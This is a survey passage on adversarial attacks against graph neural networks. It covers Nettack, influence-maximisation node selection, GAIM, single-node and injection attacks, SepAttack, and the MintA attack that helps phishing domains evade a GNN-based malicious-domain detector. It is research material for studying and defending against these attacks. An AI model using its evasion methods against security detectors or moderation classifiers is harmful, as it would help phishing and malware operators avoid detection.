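
For a given rival class c, the loss is a sum with one term for each word at each node. The score of word i at node u is

$$\Upsilon_{ui}=\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{v_0u}\left(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{old}}\right).$$

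The first factor is the two-hop weight, which is how much node u's features contribute to the target after two rounds of averaging. The second is how much more the word supports the rival class than the current one. Adding a word with a positive score raises the loss by that score, and deleting a word with a negative score raises it by the score's absolute value. The attacker gains nothing by changing a word that supports the rival class and is already present.

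Suppose a target paper t has two neighbours, a and b. Paper a has no other links, while b links to eight other papers, none of which link to t or a. The formula for $\hat{A}$ then gives two-hop weights of 0.340 for a and 0.079 for b. The model labels t "neural networks", and the closest rival class is "theory". The word "theorem" favours "theory" by 1.5, and "neuron" favours "neural networks" by 0.6.

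| Candidate flip | Two-hop weight | Difference in class weights | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "theorem" to paper b | 0.079 | +1.5 | 0.119 |
| Delete "neuron" from paper a | 0.340 | −0.6 | **0.204** |

Nettack would delete "neuron" first. The word matters less than "theorem", but the paper containing it has far more influence on the target. If the loss starts at −0.30, the deletion raises it to −0.096. Adding "theorem" then raises it to 0.023 and flips the label, although neither change would have been enough alone.

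The target's own two-hop weight in this example is 0.311, so editing paper a affects the target's label slightly more than editing the target itself, because a has so few links that its own words dominate its average. Neighbours usually have less influence than this. If every node has d neighbours, the target's own weight is 1/(d+1), and the weight of a neighbour that shares no other neighbours with it is 2/(d+1)². When d is 9, these weights are 0.1 and 0.02, so an influence attacker needs about five flips to match one flip at the target.

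Nettack makes the permitted change with the highest score, rescores the remaining changes, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Feature flips don't affect each other's scores as long as the rival class stays the same, so this greedy procedure finds the best set of flips for that class. It can still miss a better set aimed at a class that starts with a lower score but is easier to raise.

Links are harder to handle than features. Adding a link changes the number of links at both ends, which changes the two-hop weights and therefore the value of other changes, so the greedy choice is only an approximation. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each two-hop weight in constant time, so Nettack can score a new link exactly instead of relying on a gradient. In their tests, the gradient for a link sometimes had the wrong sign. The surrogate is linear in the features, so the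 gradient gives the exact effect of a feature change.

### Which added words look normal

One odd word can stand out in an abstract, so a small budget doesn't guarantee that a change will be hard to notice. Nettack therefore adds a word to a paper only if the word has appeared before with enough of the paper's other words.

The test uses a second graph, in which the nodes are words and a link joins two words that occur together in at least one paper. Imagine choosing one of paper u's original words at random and then moving to a random word linked to it. The probability of arriving at word i is

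$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $S_u$ is the set of the paper's original words, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words that j has occurred with. Nettack may add word i if this probability exceeds a threshold. Zügner and colleagues set the threshold at half the highest achievable probability, which is that of a word that has occurred with every word in the paper.

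For example, suppose a paper contains "posterior", "sampling" and "approach", which have occurred with 10, 40 and 200 other words respectively. The highest achievable probability is (1/10 + 1/40 + 1/200)/3, or about 0.043, so the threshold is about 0.022. "Bayesian", which has occurred only with "posterior", has a probability of 0.033 and passes. "Chemical", which has occurred with "sampling" and "approach" but not with "posterior", has a probability of 0.010 and fails. Words that have occurred with few others count for more, so a word can't pass merely by having appeared with common ones.

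The test guarantees that every added word has a precedent, but it leaves the attacker considerable freedom. Deleting words is always allowed because it creates no new combinations, so an attacker with a large enough budget could delete every word in a paper. The test compares each added word only with the paper's original words, so two added words can both pass even if they have never occurred together. It also treats a single joint occurrence anywhere in the data the same as a hundred.

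As evidence that the test helps, Zügner and colleagues compared the words that Nettack changed most often with and without it. With the test, the words changed in Cora's neural-network papers included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which had already occurred 25 and 28 times in that class. Without it, they included "efforts", which had occurred twice, and "david", which had never occurred. The words chosen with the test are clearly more plausible, but this doesn't show that a reader or a detection program would miss the changes.

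The ten most frequently changed words in each class made up about half of all feature changes, and a defender could look for this concentration. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the extended journal version of the study, identifies patterns in the attacks as a first step towards detecting them.

A separate test allows only link changes that keep the distribution of links per node close to the original. Nettack still succeeded under both restrictions.

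### Results in 2018

Zügner and colleagues used two citation networks and a network of political blogs. They kept only the largest connected part of each network, which left 2,810 papers in a version of Cora called Cora-ML, 2,110 papers in CiteSeer and 1,222 blogs. For each dataset they made five random splits with 20% of the nodes labelled. They used half of the labelled nodes to train the surrogate and the other half to decide when to stop training.

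In each split, they attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly, choosing 20 for their extreme margins and 20 at random. For influence attacks, they chose five random neighbours of the target as attacker nodes. They set the budget to the target's number of links plus two, because they had found nodes with many links harder to attack.

The Nettack study compared changing features, links and both together only on the surrogate model, using Cora. Changing links raised the loss more than changing features, and changing both raised it most, with about three changes enough to flip a label. The study gives no success rate for feature changes alone against a real GCN. Its main results, shown below for a GCN retrained after each attack, come from attacks that could change both features and links.

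| Share of targets classified correctly | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links added to the target | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, by influence | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Even without an attack, the retrained GCN got some targets wrong, because its mistakes differ from the surrogate's.

The influence attack reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points on Cora-ML and 26 on CiteSeer without modifying the target directly, so damage spreads through neighbours. It spread less on the blogs, where accuracy fell by 7 points. A blog has about 27 links on average, compared with about six for a paper in Cora-ML and four in CiteSeer. Five attacker nodes are therefore a small share of a typical blog's neighbours, but most or all of a typical paper's.

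Direct attacks, which change the target itself, were far more effective than influence attacks, which change its neighbours instead. Even randomly linking the target to nodes from other classes did more damage than the changes Nettack chose at neighbours. Direct attacks still worked when Nettack was given only 10% of the graph around the target, while influence attacks needed about 75% of the graph and more changes.

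The changes transferred to two other methods, Column Network and DeepWalk. Column Network is another neural network for linked data, and its accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 84% to 17% under direct attack and to 68% under influence attack. DeepWalk represents nodes using only their links, so only Nettack's link changes could affect it.

In the 2018 study, having many neighbours appears to offer little protection. Under direct attack, the GCN correctly classified only 0.3% of targets with up to five links and 5% of those with at least 100. However, the attacker could make up to 102 changes for a target with 100 links, compared with three for a target with one link.

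The surrogate shows how much this matters for features. Suppose again that every node has d neighbours, the attacker edits only the target's words, and all the flipped words are equally useful. Each flip then has a weight of 1/(d+1). The table gives the total rise in the loss as a multiple of one word's difference in class weights.

| Neighbours of the target | Five flips | Flips equal to links plus two |
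|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 1.01 |

The effect falls steeply as the number of neighbours grows if the budget is fixed, but hardly falls with the 2018 budget, because the extra flips make up for the smaller weight of each one. A real attacker would run out of useful words to flip, so they would compensate less fully than in this example. Still, the 2018 results can't show how well neighbours protect a target from an attacker with limited resources.

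### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tested attacks with fixed budgets of one to five changes. They also replaced the 2018 method of choosing targets, which does not depend on how many links a node has. Their 50 targets are the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and ten random ones.

This selection made attacks look weaker. In tests with link changes, adding the two groups of targets chosen by number of links lowered the attacks' success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by about 15 points on PubMed. On Cora, the three strongest attacks succeeded on average against 88% of papers with one link, 61% of those with five and 31% of those with ten, although the decline was not perfectly steady.

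Ngo and colleagues also criticise the 2018 study for not publishing its data splits or reporting standard deviations, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The study reported results for GCN, Column Network and DeepWalk, so their statement that it tested only one model is wrong.

Most of the benchmark concerns links, but an appendix tests "feature-attack variants" of Nettack and four other methods. These attacks target four undefended models. GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE each combine neighbours' features in one way, while PNA uses several at once. Ngo and colleagues chose each model's settings on validation data, as a practitioner would, and averaged the results over five splits with three runs each.

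The table shows the percentage of targets that Nettack's variant misled after training, with one change and with five.

| Model | Cora, 1 | Cora, 5 | CiteSeer, 1 | CiteSeer, 5 | PubMed, 1 | PubMed, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.3 | 63.3 | 25.1 | 59.2 | 35.2 | 58.9 |
| GIN | 24.4 | 61.9 | 20.8 | 60.0 | 21.2 | 49.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 24.4 | 64.8 | 21.2 | 62.7 | 22.4 | 45.9 |
| PNA | 33.9 | 64.1 | 31.6 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 63.5 |

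Eight years after its publication, Nettack was still the strongest of the five methods overall. Its average rank across all models, datasets, budgets and both types of timing was 1.52, compared with 2.56 for FGA, a gradient-based attack. However, PR-BCD, which uses a GCN as its surrogate, generally did better against GCNs on Cora and CiteSeer. Nettack's advantage may also depend on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share labels. In the tests with link changes, it ranked second worst of seven attacks on two Wikipedia networks where linked pages often have different labels.

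Nettack often succeeded more when the model was retrained on the altered data. With one change on Cora, for example, it misled GIN on 38.9% of targets after retraining and 24.4% without it. Some of this increase probably comes from retraining itself rather than the attack, because the targets were nodes that the original model had classified correctly, and a retrained model can get low-margin nodes wrong even on clean data, as happened in 2018.

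The target's number of links affected the success rate much more than the choice of model did. Across the feature-attack tests, the average success rate was 94.85% on targets with few links and only 11.92% on those with many. The models had no defences in these tests, so the low rate reflects the protection that neighbours provide when the attacker can make at most five changes. This is consistent with the calculation for fixed budgets above and with the 2018 results, in which attackers with far larger budgets succeeded against well-connected targets.

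It is less clear how much damage feature changes do by themselves. In the benchmark, the feature-attack variants have success rates close to those of link attacks. On Cora, a single change by Nettack misled a GCN on 29.3% of targets in the feature tests and 29.6% in the link tests, although the 2018 comparison found links more powerful. When *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* limited Nettack to feature flips, five flips misled only 19.5% of Cora targets directly and 16.5% through neighbours, compared with 63.3% in the benchmark. Different targets and training may explain part of this gap. The gap may also exist because the benchmark's variants could still change links, so the lower figures are a safer guide to the effect of features alone.

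## Attackers who control a few accounts and cannot see the model

Nettack's influence attacks edit five of a target's neighbours, but on a real network an attacker would first have to gain control of those accounts. Ma, Ding and Mei, in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), object that attack studies mostly ignore this difficulty. They argue that even a strict budget is unrealistic if the attacker can use it on any node. On a social network, an attacker usually has a few bot accounts, which are unlikely to be prominent, and would struggle to alter a celebrity's profile. The attacker may know roughly what type of model the platform uses, but not its parameters or training labels.

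Their threat model lets the attacker see the graph and choose a set S of nodes to edit, subject to

$$|S|\le r\quad\text{and}\quad d_i\le m\ \text{ for every } i\in S,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of links at node i, counting one to itself. In the experiments, r is 1% of the nodes, or 27 papers in Cora, and the cap m excludes roughly the best-connected 10% or 30% of nodes. At each chosen node, the attacker changes 2% of the features, or 28 of Cora's 1,433 words, by adding the same vector ε to the node's feature row. The aim is to cause as many wrong labels as possible after training, without seeing the model's parameters or any of its predictions.

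The number of links is only a rough guide to how hard an account is to take over, since a neglected account can have many links and a weak password. The cap still stops an attack from succeeding simply by editing the hubs of the network.

### Choosing nodes with random walks

An attacker who can see the model can find the most useful nodes with gradients, which measure how much each feature affects the loss. Ma, Ding and Mei show that an attacker who cannot see the model can approximate this well from the links alone. Let $[M^L]_{ji}$ be the probability that a random walk starting at node j is at node i after L steps, where each step chooses with equal probability among the current node and its neighbours. In a GCN that takes plain means and has no ReLU, this probability equals the weight of node i's features in node j's scores after L layers.

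ReLU complicates this because it blocks some of the routes through the network. If every route stays open independently with the same probability ρ, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\right]=\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W,$$

where $H_j$ contains node j's class scores and W is the product of the learned weights. The attacker doesn't know W, but it is the same for every pair of nodes. If the labels and the model's typical mistakes also follow the same distribution everywhere in the graph, the expected rise in the loss from editing node i is proportional to

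$$I_i=\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}.$$

In the simplest strategy, RWCS (random walk column sum), the attacker edits the permitted nodes with the highest scores. In the six-node path with one round of averaging, node 2 scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/6, while node 3 scores 1. Node 2 is more useful to the attacker because node 1 has no other neighbour and so depends heavily on it.

RWCS raised the loss almost linearly as the edits became stronger, but accuracy soon stopped falling. An edit that makes an already wrong prediction worse raises the loss without causing a new mistake. Suppose an attacker can edit two of three candidates, and a node's label flips when the total influence on it exceeds 0.15.

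| Candidate | Nodes it affects | Influence on each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| b | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| c | 5, 6, 7 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

RWCS picks a and b, which flip four labels. Picking a and c would flip seven.

A corrected version, GC-RWCS, avoids such overlaps. For each node in the graph, it lists the 30 nodes with the most influence on that node. It picks the permitted node that appears on the most lists, discards those lists, rules out the picked node's direct neighbours, and repeats. The attacker has to guess the model's number of layers, L, but the guess matters little. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, varying the guess from three to seven typically changed the results by less than two percentage points, although the attacked models had two or seven layers.

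Ma, Ding and Mei justify the greedy choice by arguing that the number of wrong labels has nearly diminishing returns, meaning that each added node gains less as the set grows. They rely on the demanding assumption that if editing a group of nodes flips some labels, editing just one suitable member of the group would flip more than r/(r+1) of them, where r is the number of edits. With 27 edits in Cora, that share is 96%, so the argument applies only to edits strong enough to flip labels almost entirely on their own.

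With the 10% cap, GC-RWCS lowered the accuracy of a seven-layer JK-Net, which combines the outputs of all its layers, from 86.2% to 52.7% on Cora. Attacking randomly chosen nodes lowered it to 68.8%. RWCS without the correction did worse than random choice, leaving accuracy at 71.2%. A two-layer GCN was much harder to attack. GC-RWCS lowered its accuracy only from 85.6% to 78.5%, and picking the permitted nodes with the most links worked equally well.

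### Thresholds and influence maximisation

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replaced these rules of thumb with an explicit objective, the number of wrong labels. Under the same assumption about ReLU, node j gets a wrong label when

$$\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji}>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\frac{\bar H_{jy_j}-\bar H_{jk}}{(W_k-W_{y_j})^{\top}\varepsilon}.$$

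Here $B=M^L$, $y_j$ is the correct class and k is the rival class. The numerator is the node's margin before the attack, and the denominator measures how far the vector ε shifts the scores towards the rival. If the margin is 0.3 and the shift is 2, the threshold is 0.15, as in the example above. If ε shifts the scores away from every rival and towards the correct class, the threshold is infinite, and no number of edits with that shared vector can flip any node in that class.

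The attacker's problem resembles influence maximisation, the task of choosing a few members of a social network to persuade so that as many others as possible follow. There, each person is persuaded once enough of their contacts have been. In the attack, influence does not cascade, because a misclassified node keeps its original features and so passes on nothing new.

This attacker doesn't know the thresholds, and finding the best set of nodes would be NP-hard even with them. Ma, Deng and Mei treat the thresholds as random and maximise the expected number of wrong labels. They prove that this expectation is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns as nodes are added, if the probability density of each threshold never rises over positive values. The thresholds don't have to be independent. Under this condition, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the node that raises the expectation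 most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

If the thresholds are uniform between −b and a, the objective is

$$h(S)=\frac{1}{a+b}\sum_j\left(\min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji},\,a\Big)+b\right).$$

InfMax-Unif counts influence on a node only up to a limit, a. With a = 0.2 in the example, the greedy algorithm picks candidate a first, then candidate c, because candidate b would add nothing. RWCS is the special case in which the limit is infinite, so all influence counts. InfMax-Norm assumes a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, which makes the limit gradual rather than sharp.

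The guarantee covers the average damage over the assumed distribution, not the damage to any particular model. To check the assumption, the researchers trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora and plotted the thresholds of randomly selected nodes. In most cases the density fell over positive values, as assumed. But neighbouring nodes have correlated thresholds, so the number of wrong labels could differ considerably from its expected value.

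The table shows accuracy under the 10% cap, in percent. GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Nodes edited | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Random | 77.6 | 71.5 | 79.1 | 72.8 |
| Most links | 73.4 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 62.2 |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0 | 57.5 | 70.4 | 55.4 |
| InfMax-Unif | **68.8** | **55.9** | 69.5 | 53.7 |
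| InfMax-Norm | 69.1 | 57.1 | **67.5** | **52.5** |

The best strategy for choosing nodes did 9 to 20 points more damage than random choice. InfMax improved on GC-RWCS by only one to three points, so the theory contributed less to this gain than the earlier correction for overlaps. Tightening the cap to exclude the top 30% of nodes raised the GAT's accuracy under InfMax-Unif on PubMed from 53.7% to 64.1%, but helped the GCN on Cora by only three points.

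The feature edits are less realistic than the choice of nodes. The 2021 attack added or subtracted 10 at each selected feature, but Cora's features are all 0 or 1, so no real abstract could produce the resulting values. Under the 2020 conditions, with a strength of 1, InfMax-Unif left the GCN's accuracy on Cora at 77.9% instead of 68.8%.

The perturbation vector also required information that the attacker is assumed not to have. In 2020 the researchers chose its features using gradients from the attacked model, averaged over all nodes, in place of domain knowledge. Ma, Deng and Mei concede that this was not completely black-box, and they used 20 separately trained GCNs instead. Those models were still trained on the dataset's labels. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can choose nodes without access to the model, but not that the attacker could also work out which words to change.

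### Choosing nodes and features together

Applying the same vector to every attacked node ignores the differences between nodes. In a citation graph, for example, a word that moves one paper's neighbours towards a wrong label may move another's towards the right one. In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead use a single procedure to choose both the nodes and a separate edit for each one.

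GAIM trains a GCN without ReLU as a surrogate, as Nettack does. For each permitted node i and each nearby node j, the attacker can compute the best edit directly from the surrogate. The attacker moves every feature to whichever end of its allowed range favours the rival class, then keeps only the most useful changes that fit the budget. Node i's score is the largest number of nearby nodes that such edits could flip to the same wrong class. The class must be the same because words that push one node towards "theory" may cancel out words that push another towards "genetics". The final edit at node i combines the changes that appear most often among the best edits for nearby nodes.

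GAIM keeps binary features at 0 or 1, which makes its edits more plausible than adding 10 to them. Yang and colleagues used the same limits as before, 1% of nodes and 2% of features, with the best-connected 10% excluded. They obtained these accuracies, in percent:

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Random nodes | 82.6 | 71.6 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
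| InfMax-Unif | 83.5 | **52.7** | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| GAIM | **67.6** | 61.2 | **61.1** | **47.8** |

GAIM did the most damage except against the GAT on Cora. The comparison with InfMax is hard to trust, though, because InfMax did worse than random choice here in three of the four columns but had beaten it by a wide margin in 2021. This may be because the two groups built the shared vector differently.

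A test that removed parts of GAIM provides better evidence. When Yang and colleagues replaced the separate edits with one shared vector, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 77.7% instead of 67.4%. On average across three datasets and three models, the separate edits added 7.4 points to the loss of accuracy, and the rule about a common wrong class added 4.1. The content of the edits therefore matters as well as their location.

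Yang and colleagues call the attack black-box because it never uses the target model. But training the surrogate on the target graph requires labels, so it is grey-box under the definitions of Ngo and colleagues.

GAIM also scales to larger graphs. On Reddit, which has 232,965 nodes, editing 0.1% of them lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%. However, Reddit's node features are embeddings (numerical summaries), and the attacker could set each one to any value between the lowest and highest in the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues attribute the large drop to this wide range.

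### A single attacker node

Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, limited the attacker to editing one node other than the victim. They ran the attack separately for each test node, so a nine-point drop in accuracy means that about 9% of victims were misclassified after an edit tailored to each, not that a single edit changed the predictions for 9% of the graph. Unlike the attackers above, this one has the model, or a close imitation of it, and uses its gradients to choose the edit.

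The table gives a two-layer GCN's accuracy, in percent. The Twitter dataset contains 95,415 users, and the model predicts which of them are hateful.

| Attacker node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Random, within reach of the victim | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Random, not a direct neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Chosen by gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
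| The victim's neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The victim itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy fell by 9 points when the attacker node was chosen at random and by 25 points when it was the neighbour with the fewest links. An attacker can find that neighbour without access to the model, and on the three citation networks it was a better choice than the node with the largest gradient.

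This result weakens the case for treating well-connected accounts as the main danger. Hubs are useful for causing many errors at once, but the best account for misleading one victim may have few links, and a cap on links does not protect such accounts. A neighbour with few links can outweigh the victim's own features, as in the Nettack example. For a victim with 45 neighbours, about the average on Twitter, one round of averaging gives a neighbour with no other links a weight of 0.104 and the victim itself only 0.022. This probably also explains why, on Twitter, editing a chosen neighbour did much more damage than editing the victim.

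Some experiments allowed large edits relative to the number of features a node has. On Cora the attacker could change 14 words, and the average paper has about 19. On CiteSeer Finkelshtein and colleagues allowed 37 changes, although the average paper has about 33 words and they say they keep the number of changes below the average node's number of features. On Twitter they allowed changes to 10% of the features, about twice the share that an average user has. The InfMax and GAIM experiments allowed 28 changes per paper on Cora, which also exceeds the average paper's word count.

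Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder than causing any error. Even when acting through the neighbour with the fewest links, the attacker succeeded for only 17% of victims on Cora and 31% on CiteSeer. These rates fall well short of the paper's statement that an attacker can make the network give any target a chosen label.

The attack grows steadily stronger as the attacker controls more nodes. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 74.3% with one random attacker node to 59.7% with five. Erasing the attacker node's features left accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.8%, so the attacker must add misleading content.

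### Creating accounts instead of taking them over

Finkelshtein and colleagues also tried adding a new node with one link to the victim, which lowered accuracy on PubMed to 10.1%. Much recent work on restricted attackers involves adding nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that an attacker may lack permission to edit existing nodes or links, but can add nodes without changing anything already in the graph. This extends the 2020 objection about celebrity accounts to every account the attacker doesn't own. However, other people may have to accept the new account's links.

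These attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), the attacker knows the correct labels of only a small subset of test nodes and trains a surrogate model on them. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) instead queries the target model while searching for nodes to add, and reports that this is more effective and more efficient than using a surrogate. For an attacker who only edits features, Ma, Deng and Mei suggest using a few queries to estimate the thresholds, which would replace the weakest assumption in their method.

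*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) still describes black-box node insertion as relatively unexplored, and *PEANUT* (2026) adds another method that works after training. Because all these attacks add links as well as features, their success rates don't show whether the earlier results on feature edits alone are correct.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* more directly supports the 2020 finding that an attacker can choose nodes from the links alone. It finds that the best way to divide feature changes among nodes depends on how many links each node has and not on the model, although the largest changes go to the well-connected nodes that a cap would exclude. The earlier results are therefore still evidence about where to attack, but their exact accuracy figures are less reliable because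 they depend on unusually large edits and on labels that a real attacker might not have.

### Domains that belong to the attacker

People who run phishing sites or spread malware register their own domains, so they don't need to take over anyone else's node. Security companies look for such domains in DNS logs, which record who looked up each domain name and which IP address it led to. A graph neural network can use these records to link domains and label them malicious or benign. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) cites a phishing study in which three attackers owned 19, 106 and 309 domains.

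The detector they attacked uses 21 features per domain, of which they consider only five editable: the length of the name and whether it contains digits, starts with "www", has a one-character part or repeats a prefix in a particular way. An attacker can't simply switch to an address ending in ".edu", for example, because registering one requires accreditation.

When an attacker owns several linked domains, an edit that makes one look harmless can make its neighbour look more suspicious. Nazzal and colleagues applied an existing attack to 100 domains one at a time. It hid a single domain more than 80% of the time, but the success rate fell considerably as they attacked more domains.

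The MintA attack chooses each domain's edit by its combined effect on that domain and on the attacker's neighbouring domains. The attacker queries the detector 600 times, trains a surrogate model on the answers, computes an ideal edit, and adjusts the five editable features to match it as closely as possible. The attacker needs no information about other people's domains.

The researchers tested feature edits on two sets of 100 domains. They registered one set themselves and drew the other from known malicious domains.

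| Average number of domains | Registered for the test | Known to be malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 29.6 | 93.3 |
| Hidden by the attack | 23.7 | 71.8 |
| Newly detected because of the attack | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Detected after the attack | 15.1 | 22.8 |

MintA hid 80% of the detected domains in the first set, but it also made the detector flag some it had missed, so the number detected only halved. One reason may be that MintA's formula maximises the size of the change in a domain's scores without specifying its direction. The second set is closer to the real problem because the registered domains hosted nothing malicious. The attack reduced detections in that set by about three quarters.

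The edits also affected domains that the attacker didn't own. Among direct neighbours, about 29 of 266 detected domains escaped detection, while 7 of 67 others became flagged. Nazzal and colleagues consider these changes too subtle to raise suspicion, but the owner of a legitimate site that gets blocked might well complain.

Renaming a domain can change its links as well as its features, because the detector links domains with similar names. Some of MintA's success could therefore come from links that appeared or disappeared when the names changed. Renaming also has a practical drawback, since any phishing message already sent would still point to the old address.

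## The worst change when every node can be edited

The attackers in the previous section controlled a few nodes and often couldn't see the model. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani consider an attacker who can edit every node and knows the trained weights. For a simplified GCN, they derive a formula for the change in features that moves the class scores furthest. They call the resulting attack SepAttack and also use the formula to train models that resist it.

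The attacker has one budget for the whole feature table. If ΔX contains the change to every feature of every node, the budget γ limits the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|\Delta X\|_F^2=\sum_{u,i}\Delta X_{ui}^2\le\gamma .$$

Flipping one binary feature uses one unit of the budget. The attacker could use the same unit to add 0.1 to each of 100 word features instead. There is no per-node budget, so the attacker can concentrate the changes on a few nodes.

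Finding the exact worst change is intractable when features are binary and the model uses ReLU. Mafi and colleagues therefore allow fractional changes and leave out ReLU, as Nettack's surrogate model does.

### A pattern over nodes times a mix of features

Without ReLU, the class scores of a GCN with L layers are $\hat A^L X W$, where W is the product of all the weight tables. Adding ΔX to the features changes the scores by

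$$\hat A^L(X+\Delta X)W-\hat A^L X W=\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W .$$

The original features cancel, so the best attack on this network doesn't depend on them. The attacker wants to make the product on the right as large as possible. Its size here is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a table can lengthen a vector. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, which gives a ceiling:

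$$\|\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2\;\le\;\|\hat A^L\|_2\,\|\Delta X\|_2\,\|W\|_2\;\le\;1\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}\cdot\sigma_1 .$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the norm of W, and the budget limits the norm of ΔX to at most $\sqrt\gamma$. Mafi and colleagues obtain the same upper bound through a longer derivation that uses the eigenvectors of $\hat A$.

The graph contributes a factor of 1 because GCN averaging never lengthens a pattern of values over the nodes. In a connected graph, only one pattern keeps its full length, apart from scaling. It has the value $\sqrt{d+1}$ at a node with d links. When node i averages this pattern over itself and its neighbours, it gets $d_i+1$ equal terms:

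$$\sum_j \frac{\sqrt{d_j+1}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}=\frac{d_i+1}{\sqrt{d_i+1}}=\sqrt{d_i+1}.$$

The pattern therefore passes through any number of layers unchanged.

For the weights, let $w_1$ be the mix of features, with length 1, that moves the class scores most. An attacker who adds this mix at every node, in amounts that follow the pattern, reaches the ceiling:

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;p\,w_1^{\top},\qquad p_i=\sqrt{\frac{d_i+1}{\sum_k (d_k+1)}} .$$

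The separation principle is that the pattern $p$ depends only on how many links each node has, and $w_1$ only on the trained weights. The change to a node with $d$ links is proportional to $\sqrt{d+1}$, so its share of the squared budget is proportional to $d+1$. A paper with 99 links gets 50 times the share of a paper with one link.

When an attacker can edit only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues apply the same pattern, p, to those nodes alone, and call this a heuristic. The exact answer for the simplified network has the same form, but replaces p with the pattern over the permitted nodes that shrinks least under averaging. A standard singular value calculation can find this pattern.

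Mafi and colleagues also state that their ceiling bounds the worst change in the original network, with ReLU. The claim fails in a small example where one node has one feature, the feature enters two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and the output is the sum of the two units. Without ReLU the two contributions cancel, so W and the ceiling are both zero. With ReLU, flipping the feature from 0 to 1 raises the first unit to 1 and leaves the second at 0, so the output rises by 1. Multiplying the norms of the separate weight tables would give a valid ceiling, at least as high as theirs. The formula is exact for the simplified network but is not guaranteed to bound the change in a real GCN.

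### The six-node path with GCN averaging

In the six-node path, the two end nodes have one link each and the four inner nodes have two. Each node's share of the squared budget is proportional to its number of links plus one. These values add up to 16 across the path, so each end node gets 2/16, or 1/8, of the squared budget, and each inner node gets 3/16.

Suppose γ is 4, the amount needed to reverse one feature from −1 to +1. The network averages once and has no learned weights. The last column of the table shows a different attack, which adds 0.9 at node 5 and 1.1 at node 6 and changes nothing else.

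| Node | Share of squared budget | Change from the formula | Score before | Score after | Score after editing nodes 5 and 6 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | +0.71 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 3/16 | +0.87 | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 3/16 | +0.87 | 1.00 | 1.87 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3/16 | +0.87 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 3/16 | +0.87 | −0.41 | **0.46** | **0.34** |
| 6 | 1/8 | +0.71 | −0.91 | −0.20 | **0.01** |

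The formula's attack flips only node 5's label, and subtracting the same amounts instead of adding them flips only node 4's. The other attack flips two labels with about half the budget, although its squared effect on the scores is only 1.5, compared with 4 for the formula's attack. The formula's attack uses 11/16 of its budget on nodes 1 to 4, whose scores were already positive and only increase.

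The same problem arises with several classes. SepAttack moves every node's class scores in the same direction, and only the distance varies. In the simplified network, nodes that already have the favoured label become more secure, so the change that moves the scores furthest may not cause the most errors.

### Gradient attacks on the whole feature table

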